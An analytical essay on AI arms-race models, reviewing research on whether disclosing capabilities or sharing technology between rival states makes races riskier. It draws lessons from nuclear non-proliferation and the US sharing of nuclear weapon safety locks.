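Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when information is private or absent, risk rises with decisiveness unless the risk is zero. With public information, they prove only that risk is higher in a fully decisive race than in one decided by luck. In the case they plot (μ = 1.44, η = 0.9), public information is safer than private information when decisiveness (m) is below about 6, and riskier when it is above that.

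Whether a race is safer when each side knows the other's capabilities depends on how reliably a small lead wins. Two states that know they are evenly matched drop most of their precautions when a small lead wins for certain, and restore them quickly once it doesn't. A state that can't see its rival's capabilities has to prepare for an average opponent, so it changes its behaviour more gradually.

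Whether openness makes a race more dangerous depends on the spread of capabilities and on enmity, as well as on how decisive the race is. In the plotted case, risk under public information falls slightly once m passes 20, and the table shows that the risks with and without public information are almost equal in the limit. With μ = 1, public information is slightly safer even in a fully decisive race.

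The no-information condition, in which states don't know even their own capabilities, is never riskier than the private one, because a state that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble than a weak state that doesn't. Governments can hardly choose to be ignorant of their own programmes, so this finding has little direct policy use. But it suggests that the early years of a technology, when nobody knows whose approach will work, may be safer than the later ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend disclosure mainly for novel technologies, and see more value in secrecy once a race enters its final stage.

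### Four historical illustrations

Emery-Xu and colleagues classify four cases by whether information is public or private and whether the gap between the laggard and a capable leader is large or small.

The paper's example of a race with private information and a large gap in capabilities is the missile gap, when the United States wrongly believed it was far behind the Soviet Union. The paper suggests that the United States might have built fewer missiles if Soviet leaders had proved their boasts. But the boasts were false, so an honest disclosure would have shown the Americans that they were ahead, which is a different situation in the model.

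The space race is the paper's example of a race in which information is public and the gap between rivals is small. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme a higher priority. An attempt in December failed, but the United States had a satellite in orbit by the end of January 1958. This fits the prediction that a visible, close rival makes a state hurry. However, the main danger in the space race was a rocket exploding at an American launch site, whereas the model is about a disaster that harms both sides.

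The paper uses South Africa as its example of private information and a small gap in capability. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990, all in secret, and no rival raced to match it. But it's hard to see which leading power South Africa was close to in capability. The paper discusses its relations with the two superpowers, but their arsenals were vastly larger.

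The last case, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, is an example of public information and a large gap in capabilities. Most states know they are far behind the nuclear powers and accept help with civilian nuclear technology instead of racing. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build weapons but didn't. Alliances, inspections and the threat of sanctions could explain this restraint just as well as the known gap does. North Korea did race, which the paper attributes to high enmity, but nobody measured that enmity beforehand.

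The model's builders chose one case for each combination, so these examples show how to apply the model but hardly test it. None of them measures m, η or the level of safety, and risk variously means an arms build-up, a failed launch or international isolation. A proper test would need many races, coded by people who didn't know the model's prediction.

### Openness that narrows the lead

In both models, public information reveals the gap between two states without changing it. Publishing code or research can also narrow the gap. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argues that such openness would make the last stage of a race to superintelligent AI more closely competitive. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them are near the front.

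A close race takes two options away from the leader. The first is to pause for safety work. If a safety mechanism takes another six months after the rest of the system is finished, a developer that waits for it may lose the lead to someone less careful. The second is to accept a safe system that performs worse, such as one that runs a hundred times more slowly. An army faces a milder form of this second choice when it decides whether a person must approve each interceptor shot, if its rival doesn't require approval.

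In the fully decisive race with η = 0.9, openness that cuts the leader's advantage from 0.9 to 0.45 lowers the leader's safety level from 1 to 0.5. A deliberate transfer to the laggard could have the same effect, though the giver could choose what to share.

Bostrom expects openness about safety measures and goals to help, and he favours letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. His concern is openness about source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities. Such openness probably has a weaker effect in current military AI than in his scenario, because published code doesn't give a rival the combat footage or trained crews it also needs. The effect would be stronger if code were the main thing the rival lacked.

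### How well the assumptions fit military AI

In the models, one side wins a single prize. A key issue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage, since that worry could push otherwise responsible people to cut corners. Most military AI offers no such advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low enmity in a race for a next-generation fighter jet or tank, because coming second is only a little worse than winning. The same is probably true of software that predicts when a helicopter part will fail.

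Rival armies also tend to field their systems side by side, so the loser's precautions matter too. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model to cover this. When a state's safety work partly protects against a disaster that would follow its rival's victory, the state gets less of the benefit and so does less of that work. In the no-information condition, with a fully decisive race, μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, the risk rises from 20% to 56% if the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's. Risk also rises in their simulations with public information. This makes the case for sharing safety methods stronger than it is in the basic model, but has little bearing on whether to share capabilities.

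Real races may have more than two competitors, and the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues cover this in the fully decisive case. With five competitors, η = 0.9 and μ = 3, the risk is 33% with no information, 46% with private information and 51% with public information, compared with 0%, 13% and 27% for two competitors. The ranking stays the same but the differences shrink, because some of the leading competitors are likely to be close together regardless of what anyone knows. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that, beyond a certain number of firms, companies race to build human-level AI even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off.

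A more serious limitation is that each state in the basic model makes one choice with a fixed capability, so it can't slow down in response to its rival. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that keep advancing until they decide to stop, while the risk of a disaster that would ruin both grows. Fudenberg and Koh think the model may also apply to states. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, rational firms stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, the race can continue forever, because a firm that stops can't count on its rival noticing in time.

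However, faster detection doesn't always help, because it also lets each firm wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. When the firms have moderate trust in each other's rationality, better monitoring can at first eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, and restore it only once detection is very fast. A second paper by the same economists, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), finds that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because the delay gives a firm that cheats time to build a lead.

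These results are compatible with those of Emery-Xu and colleagues because the two concern different information. A state that wants to reward restraint needs to know whether its rival is still developing its system, but not necessarily how good that system is. So rivals might gain from reporting a pause in development or testing even where an exact comparison of capabilities would lead them to speed up. They would still need a way to check the reports.

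People may also respond to a rival less cautiously than the models predict. In the fully decisive model, a competitor that is far behind chooses more safety than one that is close. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but raised their own risk of a setback. In regressions covering 338 participants, people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and those who had fallen behind tended to take more risks.

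The evidence for the opponent's influence is fairly consistent across the researchers' analyses. The effect of falling behind is less certain. It was statistically significant in one full version of the regression (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Both preregistered hypotheses, about the size of the risk and people's attitudes to it, failed, and the researchers found these patterns afterwards. They also didn't compare open races with secret ones, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that a competitor who is visibly behind will calmly stand aside, but it supports little beyond that.

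Finally, in the public condition, both sides know the truth. In practice, a government chooses what to reveal, and rivals can learn from that choice. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models an AI laboratory that can publish proof of a danger it has found. The warning helps others protect themselves, but a rival may also infer from it that the laboratory is advanced, and speed up.

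Suppose 60% of laboratories that find such a danger are advanced, and the rival speeds up only if it thinks a laboratory that gives a warning is at least 50% likely to be advanced. A warning is worth 2 to any laboratory, before the cost of preparing it. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 2 and a less advanced one loses 1. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. Advanced laboratories then warn only two thirds as often as the others, so they make up exactly 50% of the laboratories that warn. If a subsidy raises the value of a warning from 2 to 3, both kinds of laboratory warn more often, but the rival speeds up after three quarters of warnings.

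So disclosures may come mostly from those with the least to hide, even when all of them are true. More encouragingly, Ding also finds that if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, its voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident, even with a faster rival. This result depends on verifiable evidence, which boasts about military AI usually lack.

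The basic model also leaves out one-sided disclosure. In *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti study firms competing to be first to invest in a risky project, each with its own evidence about whether the project is good. They find that policies promoting disclosure by everyone can backfire, especially when competition is severe. Because the firms disclose evidence about the project rather than their own strength, the finding doesn't predict how armies would behave, but it is a reason not to assume that more disclosure is always better.

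### How decisive is military AI?

There seems to be no published estimate of m for military AI. In the model, m is how reliably the better-prepared programme finishes first, which is easy to confuse with how decisive a weapon is in battle. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes how militaries elsewhere moved money into autonomous systems and drone defences as drones proved decisive in Ukraine. That is evidence of how much a state could lose by falling behind, so it bears on enmity rather than m.

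Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging decisiveness by how certain scientists and officials are about the path ahead. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take, and spending on the project reached 0.4% of American GDP by 1944. They read this as a rise in decisiveness. The method has a weakness with AI, because people who want money for a programme have a reason to sound certain.

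Records of past projects would be better evidence. For many military AI systems, researchers could compare the competing teams' staff, data and test results a year before anyone fielded a working version, then check how often the stronger team was first. If it nearly always was, m is high. Ukraine's many drone developers offer an unusual number of such contests, although they are on the same side and share some data. Forecasts would help too. If separate teams predict very different dates for the same capability, and some prove too early and others too late, luck probably matters a great deal.

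Researchers would also need to know how much time skipping a test saves. If cutting three months of testing gets a system into service only two weeks sooner, because crews still have to train on it, a state gives up safety for very little. Procurement records could show the time saved, but militaries rarely publish them in enough detail.

The answer will probably differ between systems. Recognising drones in camera images mostly means improving known methods, so the better-resourced team may well win, but falling slightly behind a rival would not be a catastrophe. Nobody yet knows whether AI can reliably track missile submarines, which suggests that better resources would do little to determine the winner for now, although the losing side could fear for its whole deterrent. Disclosure looks least risky while it is still uncertain whether submarine tracking will work. It could be most dangerous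 if a method began to work in trials and two hostile states, both close to deploying it, were told how close the other was.

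## What happens when the leader gives technology to the laggard?

In the race models above, a leader that gives technology to a close rival narrows its lead, which can make the race more dangerous. Those models leave out anything the rival might promise in return. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), describes a bargain in which the leader passes on older discoveries and the laggard stays out of the race for the most powerful technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps states use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they don't build weapons with it.

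### How the bargain works

Two states each have a stock of ordinary AI discoveries, and the leader has a few more than the laggard. In every period, each state decides whether to fund research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. The state that is ahead then decides how many of its extra discoveries, if any, to give to the other.

At some unknown point, the next discovery at the frontier is transformative AI, which ends the race. The state that finds it gains in every later period, and the other state loses.

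Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes an ordinary discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader ever fails to share, or the laggard ever does research, the bargain ends for good and both states race. Game theorists call this permanent punishment a grim trigger.

The bargain saves the laggard the cost of research. It also reduces accidents, because one state is experimenting instead of two and the laggard receives designs the leader has already tested. But the laggard gives up any chance of reaching transformative AI first.

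### A worked example

Stafford and Trager illustrate the bargain with the following values, measured against a research cost of 1 per period.

| Symbol | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.95 | A benefit next period is worth 95% of the same benefit now |
| ν | 0.4 | Chance that a period of research produces a discovery |
| θ | 0.1 | Chance that a new discovery at the front is transformative AI |
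| λϕ | 0.25 | Average accident damage that each state doing research causes to both, per period (the loss λ times the chance ϕ) |
| α | 0.9 | Benefit per period from one discovery, which goes entirely to the leader if only the leader has it and in equal halves if both do |
| τ | 1 | What the winner gains in each period after the race |
| κ | 4 | What the loser suffers in each period after the race |

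With these values, the leader has a 4% chance of finding transformative AI in each period, so the wait averages 25 periods. It also has a 36% chance in each period of making an ordinary discovery and sharing an older one. Each shared discovery gives the laggard 0.45 in every later period, which is worth 8.55 when the discovery is shared. After subtracting losses from accidents, the laggard gains an average of 2.83 per period, or 32.1 over the whole wait after discounting. The leader then wins, which gives the laggard a loss of 34.5 in today's terms. The bargain is therefore worth −2.4 to the laggard, which accepts it only if racing would be worse.

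If the laggard races, it wins 35% of the time from a gap of 1 and 24% of the time from a gap of 2. The leader is tempted to break the bargain just after making a discovery. Withholding the older discovery it owes saves it 8.55, but the gap grows by one and a race begins. The leader loses that race 17% of the time if the gap grows from 2 to 3, and 12% of the time if it grows from 3 to 4.

| Gap | Laggard: bargain | Laggard: race | Leader: share | Leader: withhold | Result |
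|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 35.3 | 32.2 | The laggard defects |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 35.3 | 34.5 | The bargain holds |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 35.3 | 35.8 | The leader defects |

At larger gaps the leader has even less reason to share. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, because the leader shares only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. The effect depends on high stakes. If the harm from losing were 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader would never share because it would have too little to fear from a race.

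The effect also depends on how valuable ordinary discoveries are. In the example, a period of research costs the laggard 1.25, including its own accidents, and brings in 3.42 on average even if it has no hope of winning, so it never drops out without a bargain. If each discovery were worth less than about 0.33 per period instead of 0.9, a laggard far enough behind would drop out on its own.

The example also shows how fragile the bargain could be. At a gap of 2, the leader prefers sharing by only 0.8, and the arrangement ends if the gap grows or shrinks by one discovery. Governments have no agreed unit for measuring AI knowledge, a problem Stafford and Trager set aside. They suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose agreed milestones on a schedule. The threat of a permanent race is also doubtful. Both states would gain from reviving the bargain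 whenever the gap returned to 2, so each might expect the other to forgive a breach.

### Why not just pay the laggard?

A leader could offer the laggard money instead of sharing its discoveries. A single large payment wouldn't work unless someone could enforce the contract, because the laggard could take the money and continue its research.

Regular payments have a different problem. While the laggard stays out of the race, the leader keeps making discoveries and the gap grows. The leader then has less to fear from a race, so it is willing to pay less. If a laggard that is far enough behind would give up, the leader can eventually stop paying without setting off a race. The laggard foresees this and starts racing just before that point. The leader foresees that and stops paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first, so the two never reach an agreement.

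Sharing discoveries avoids the problem because the gap between leader and laggard stays the same. The laggard can resume the race as easily in the fiftieth period as in the first, so the leader still has a reason to keep its word. According to Stafford and Trager, this advantage matters most when ordinary discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is a long way off. In other cases, either sharing and payments both work or only payments do.

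### What if the states can't monitor each other?

In the basic model, each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this in two ways.

In one version, the laggard can do research secretly. It can't make much use of its findings without revealing them, and an accident would expose the research, but the laggard might still reach transformative AI first. In numerical tests, this possibility destroys some bargains. Others survive because accidents are likely or damaging, or because transformative AI is so distant that secret research isn't worth the expense.

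In the other version, the laggard can't see whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader promises to hand one over at fixed intervals. The gap between them then varies with the leader's luck. If the leader makes no discoveries for long enough, the laggard catches up and the leader has nothing left to share. The laggard can't tell whether the leader is unlucky or cheating, so the bargain collapses even though neither side broke it. Some such bargains are still worth making for as long as they last.

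In each version, only one of the two states is uncertain about the other. Rivals in military AI would probably both be uncertain, and the draft doesn't test that case. It does argue that large-scale cheating would be hard to hide, because the laggard would have to hire people and buy equipment.

### When the laggard catches up

The bargain keeps the gap constant, but a larger transfer could close it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can each deploy a new technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state can also reduce the risk by deploying a weaker version than the best it can build. Each state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, 0 if it wins, and −e if it loses, where e is enmity.

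In one of the paper's settings, each attempt to use the best version a state can build has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, and each attempt to use the version one step below has a 1% chance. Suppose the laggard's best version also has a 3% chance of winning outright, and the leader eventually wins if the laggard does nothing. With enmity at 0.9, the laggard gains 0.027 on average from the chance of winning and loses 0.011 from the added risk of disaster, so it gambles. With enmity at 0.7, the gain is 0.021 and the loss is 0.033, so it waits.

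A laggard that is already taking large risks becomes less dangerous if it catches up, because it can then deploy something equally powerful at a 1% risk. With enmity at 0.9, the race has about a 41% chance of ending in disaster while one state is behind, and about a 7% chance once they are level.

The opposite can happen between less hostile states. In another setting, enmity is 0.3, and the best version causes a disaster 22% of the time and a weaker one 5%. While one state is behind, neither deploys anything. If the laggard catches up, each worries that the other will finish first, so both deploy the weaker version. The overall risk rises from about 4% to about 9%.

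The most dangerous transfer may be one that only partly closes the gap for a state too far behind to compete. Stafford and colleagues expect such a state to become more reckless as it begins to catch up. They don't recommend that other countries adjust the gap between great powers, since reducing enmity would probably work better. In their model, higher enmity never reduces the risk.

### Safer technology, riskier use

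The leader might instead share only what makes the technology safer. This can backfire through risk compensation, in which people take more risks because each one has become less dangerous.

In the low-enmity setting, suppose a safety improvement cuts the chance that the best version causes a disaster from 22% to 16%. Before the improvement, the states avoided that version and the overall risk was about 4%. Now both states find the best version worth the risk and use it whether they are ahead, behind or level, although the leader's wins 79% of the times it is used and the laggard's only 34%. The overall risk rises to about 17%. Even if the improvement had cut that chance to 6%, the overall risk would have been about 6%, still higher than before.

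Stafford and colleagues use fully autonomous weapons as an example. Major powers have held back from fielding these weapons partly because they fear terrible mistakes, and a modest improvement in reliability might persuade them to field them. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it makes a large difference, or concentrate on making a less powerful alternative safer.

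The case for sharing safety work is stronger between bitter enemies. If both sides already use the most powerful version of a technology they have, a safety improvement makes disasters less likely without tempting either side to switch to a more powerful version. So an army that already flies autonomous interceptors near a tense border is a better candidate for help with testing than one that has kept them in storage because they are unreliable. However, the paper leaves out the possibility that help with testing can also make the technology more capable.

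### The treaty behind the bargain

The idea for the sharing bargain comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between countries that could have the bomb and countries that couldn't.

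From the second half of 1967, the superpowers revised the draft to meet some of these objections. Under Article III, inspections now must not hamper peaceful nuclear work, and Article IV provides for "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful purposes. The United Nations General Assembly approved the text in June 1968.

Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in these negotiations. In 1958, American intelligence judged that several of the objecting countries could build a bomb within a decade, so the superpowers had a reason to make concessions. Most other states were far enough from a bomb to accept help with nuclear energy instead.

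The political scientist Dane Swango rejects this interpretation, arguing that the United States did not commit itself in 1968 to helping states that gave up nuclear weapons, and that it was willing to help some states outside the treaty. The link between help and restraint seems to have strengthened after India's nuclear explosion in 1974. Most major suppliers then made membership of non-proliferation agreements a condition of assistance, and Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that this persuaded some states to join.

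Only nine states have nuclear weapons, although around 40 could build them. In a book chapter, William Spaniel attributes the difference to agreements, because states that fear a new nuclear power have a reason to offer concessions to prevent one. But those concessions can be promises of protection as well as civilian technology, so the difference doesn't show how much the offers of technology contributed.

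### Did nuclear help spread the bomb?

The bargain would defeat its purpose if the shared technology helped the laggard build the forbidden technology. Researchers have looked for this effect in the history of nuclear programs, using different definitions of help.

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) examined "sensitive" nuclear assistance, meaning help with designing or building a weapon, significant quantities of weapons-grade material, or help with plants that can produce it. Such plants enrich uranium or reprocess used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. The definition excludes ordinary reactors and scientific exchanges. Twelve states received sensitive assistance, including Israel from France, China from the Soviet Union, and Pakistan from France and China.

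Kroenig compared these states with others between 1945 and 2000, allowing for differences in wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances. Sensitive help raised the chance that a state without nuclear weapons would acquire them in a given year by 711%. Among states that already had a weapons programme, the increase was 338%. When Kroenig matched recipients with similar states that had received no help, the estimate rose above 1,200%.

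These percentages come from very few events. Nine countries acquired the bomb in that period, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help. The result held when Kroenig removed each of the three in turn. But suppliers may have chosen states that were already determined to succeed, and matching on wealth or rivalries can't fully correct for that. It is still easy to believe that sensitive help makes acquisition more likely. China provided Pakistan with enrichment technology, for example, and its technicians stayed until the plant was working.

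The NPT promises peaceful technology, so evidence about civilian help is a better test of the bargain. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Recipients were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying research reactors raised the risk. Fuhrmann concludes that all forms of nuclear assistance have this effect. Stafford and Trager point out that the same study also found that states that had joined the NPT were less likely to start a weapons programme.

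In a related study of the same agreements, Fuhrmann found that suppliers tend to help their allies and the enemies of their enemies. These states may have had unusually strong reasons to want a bomb, which could explain part of the association. The association has been disputed from the start. *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) was published as a reply in the same journal a year after the original finding.

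A 2014 study by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that states that received technical aid from the IAEA on the fuel cycle, which includes making and processing reactor fuel, were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. This is awkward for the bargain of sharing technology in return for a promise not to build weapons, because the IAEA delivered the aid and also checks that states keep the promise.

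Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, reaches the more reassuring conclusion that energy programmes didn't make states significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons or, once they had a weapons programme, to complete one. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had power reactors in operation or under construction but never pursued the bomb. Only five began building a reactor before they began a weapons programme: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Of these, only Argentina had a reactor running by then, and scholars still argue about whether it wanted a bomb.

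Miller accepts that a nuclear energy programme makes it technically easier to build a bomb, but argues that it also creates political obstacles. Reactors attract spies and inspectors, and a country that depends on imported fuel has more to lose from sanctions. When Miller was writing, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. In the 1970s, the United States wholly or partly stopped planned exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or secured tighter safeguards on them.

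Both Fuhrmann and Miller could be right. A state can receive training and a research reactor without building a power station, so it may gain nuclear knowledge without coming to depend on foreign suppliers. Miller found no significant effect, but with so few weapons programmes to study, he could have missed a real one. The evidence suggests that civilian sharing is safest when the recipient needs continuing supplies and outsiders can see what it does with them, and riskier when the recipient can absorb and use the technology alone.

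### Does AI have a harmless branch?

The nuclear bargain relies on a physical difference between power reactors and the plants that make material for bombs. A country can run reactors on imported fuel without owning those plants, so suppliers and inspectors can concentrate on the plants.

AI has no obvious equivalent of an enrichment plant. An army could retrain an airport's drone-recognition model for military use with much the same computers and engineers, so inspectors visiting a data centre would see the same machines either way. Miller notes that even in the nuclear case, most countries that developed their own enrichment centrifuges did so undetected. A secret military AI project would probably be at least as hard to find.

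The bargain in Stafford and Trager's basic model doesn't need a harmless branch. All the model's discoveries lie on a single path, each building on the last, and the laggard receives only what the leader has already moved beyond. An AI leader could likewise hand over systems that are, say, two years old. The laggard could then still resume the race, which would give the leader a reason to honour the bargain but would also make it easier for the laggard to cheat.

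A leader could keep more control by running the AI on its own computers and letting the laggard use it remotely, which Stafford and Trager mention as an alternative to sharing knowledge. If the laggard broke its promise, the service would be cut off, as a supply of reactor fuel would be. But the laggard would learn little about how the system works. As with cash payments, the gap would then grow and the leader would have less reason to continue the service.

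The leader must also have something the laggard can't easily get elsewhere. Private companies develop much of the world's AI, and their methods spread quickly. A government could use export controls to make its offer more valuable, but it has nothing to trade if the laggard can download an equally good model.

A narrower bargain might be more realistic. The leader could offer AI for engine maintenance and air traffic control if its rival stops testing submarine-tracking systems at sea. This technology would do little to help the rival find submarines, and the leader could watch for some of the banned tests. But the rival would have to value better maintenance and safer airports more than the ability to find the leader's submarines, and a government that fears for its own deterrent probably wouldn't.

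## What happened when the United States shared nuclear safety technology, or offered to share defences?

A state has a reason to help a rival keep its weapons under control even if it wants nothing in return, because a missile the rival launched by accident could hit that state's cities. Since 1961 the United States has considered giving such help to four other nuclear powers. It helped two of them and refused to give the other two the most advanced devices. In the 1980s President Reagan went much further by offering to share a missile defence that didn't exist yet.

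### A lock inside the weapon

The best-known safety device of this kind is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents the use of a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It is a switch that keeps the weapon's arming circuit open until somebody enters the right code, and while the circuit is open the weapon can't explode as designed. The soldiers guarding the weapon don't have the code, which a higher command sends with the order to fire. Engineers bury the switch inside the weapon, so a thief would have to take the weapon apart to bypass it. On later models, entering too many wrong codes disables the weapon.

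Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured NATO bases in 1960 and was alarmed to find a single American soldier guarding nuclear bombs on allied aircraft. He helped persuade the US government to adopt the locks, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for the weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe.

Permissive action links (PALs), the locks on nuclear weapons, add nothing to a weapon's range or explosive power, but later PALs seem harder to share with a rival than early ones. The first were little more than combination locks. Later ones used encrypted codes, and engineers designed them together with the rest of the warhead.

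### Four decisions

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why the United States shared nuclear safety technology in some cases and withheld it in others.

Between 1961 and 1963, Americans shared the basic concept of the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock for nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union, partly through informal contacts and partly in public. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Defense Department's general counsel, John McNaughton, discussed the locks in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. The Soviet Union later put coded locks on its own weapons. It's hard to know how much the American information contributed, because Soviet leaders had always kept tight control of their warheads and might well have invented the locks anyway.

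In 1982, China's weapons scientists directly asked Agnew for help with PALs when he became the first Westerner to visit their nuclear test site at Lop Nur. He had by then left Los Alamos for private business. Siegfried Hecker (2026), a later director of Los Alamos, tells the story in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. Agnew took the request back to Washington, but Energy Department officials refused, saying that the NPT didn't allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

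Ding's Chinese case covers 1990 to 1999, when the United States again withheld complex devices. By then the two countries' weapons scientists knew each other fairly well. Five Chinese weapons scientists had visited Los Alamos in June 1988, including Yu Min, often called the father of the Chinese hydrogen bomb. In June 1990 five Americans toured Lop Nur and several other weapons sites. Hecker finds this access extraordinary, especially since the Chinese knew that three of the Americans were linked to intelligence analysis.

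The Americans were less open in return. When a Chinese delegation asked in early 1994 to see the Nevada Test Site, the Energy Department said no. Hecker travelled to China that March and found security at a civilian nuclear institute in Beijing lax or non-existent. He then gave the department a paper that proposed closer cooperation and mentioned some overtures from Chinese scientists about weapons safety and security. The exchange programme that followed began with arms control and non-proliferation instead. In 1999 a congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead secrets, and the exchanges stopped.

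Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons in May 1998. Over the next five years, American officials considered giving it permissive action links (PALs), which are coded locks for nuclear weapons, and decided against it. After the attacks of September 2001, they provided a package of simpler aid worth about $100 million. In November 2007, the New York Times reported that the package included helicopters, night-vision goggles, equipment for detecting nuclear material, and training. Pakistani officials have since said that their warheads carry coded locks of Pakistan's own design.

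Russia received much more. Soon after the Soviet Union dissolved, scientists from Los Alamos and from Arzamas-16, the institute that had built the first Soviet bomb, began working together, first on basic physics and then on protecting nuclear materials. In December 1994 the two governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement, under which weapons specialists shared technical methods for preventing accidents and unauthorised use. According to Ding, the exchange lasted until 2007.

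| Recipient | What was at stake | Political relations | Contact between engineers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Basic PAL concepts | Hostile | Slight | Shared |
| China, 1990–99 | Complex devices | Mixed | Many visits, little joint work on weapons | Withheld |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex devices | Sanctions, then partnership | Very little | Withheld, but simpler aid given |
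| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex safety methods | Good, then cooler | Regular joint work from 1992 | Shared |

### Why complexity might matter

Ding's explanation starts with the technology, which was simple enough to share as an idea. Once Soviet engineers knew that a coded switch in the arming circuit was practical, they could build one without seeing an American example, and neither side had to reveal anything about its warheads.

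A complex device also requires tacit knowledge. To help another country fit a modern lock to its weapons, American engineers would need to know where the arming circuit runs and how much space there is around it, which are among that country's most sensitive secrets. The other country's engineers would ask why the Americans had rejected simpler designs, and an honest answer might reveal a weakness in American weapons. Each side has to trust the other not to use the project for spying. Ding argues that this trust comes from earlier technical cooperation, and that without that trust governments withhold complex technology even when sharing it would make them safer.

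Other parts of the American-Chinese relationship offer some support for this. In 1981 the Chinese vice premier Fang Yi asked the Los Alamos physicist Louis Rosen how China could catch up with Western science. According to Hecker, Rosen advised him to send hundreds of young scientists abroad every year, each for at least a year. China did send some to Los Alamos. By July 1994, five Chinese specialists had also completed long visits to American laboratories to study safeguards, the methods for measuring and tracking nuclear material. They later formed the core of China's own safeguards system, so in this case people who stayed for a long time did pass on complicated knowledge.

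Ding draws on archives and 20 interviews. Interviews are probably the best way to learn whether engineers trusted each other, since memoranda rarely mention it. But people who worked on a successful exchange have a reason to believe their friendships made it succeed, and many were recalling events from decades earlier. The same caution applies to Hecker, who helped create the exchanges with both Russia and China.

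A simpler explanation is that the United States helps states it has good relations with. This fits Russia, which was friendly and weak in 1994, but not the Soviet Union, which learned about PALs in the same years as the building of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis. However, the Soviet case is the only one of the four that involves a simple warhead device. If American officials told the Soviets about PALs because the crises had frightened them, the device's simplicity may have mattered little.

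Fear of an accident may also influence when Washington helps, but it has not always been enough. American officials worried about Pakistan's weapons after September 2001, as they had about Russia's after the Soviet collapse, yet they refused to supply Pakistan with the locks.

The law is a more serious rival explanation. Article I of the NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. The treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a device before 1967. China had done so in 1964, and a lock is not a nuclear weapon, so the Energy Department's answer to Agnew looks like a very cautious reading of the treaty. Pakistan, however, is still a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, so officials could reasonably worry that work inside its warheads would count as forbidden help.

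This weakens what would otherwise be Ding's best comparison. Pakistan received night-vision goggles but not PALs from the same American government in the same period, so relations between the two countries can't explain the difference. The greater complexity of PALs can, but so can the treaty, because night-vision goggles, unlike PALs, don't involve work on a warhead.

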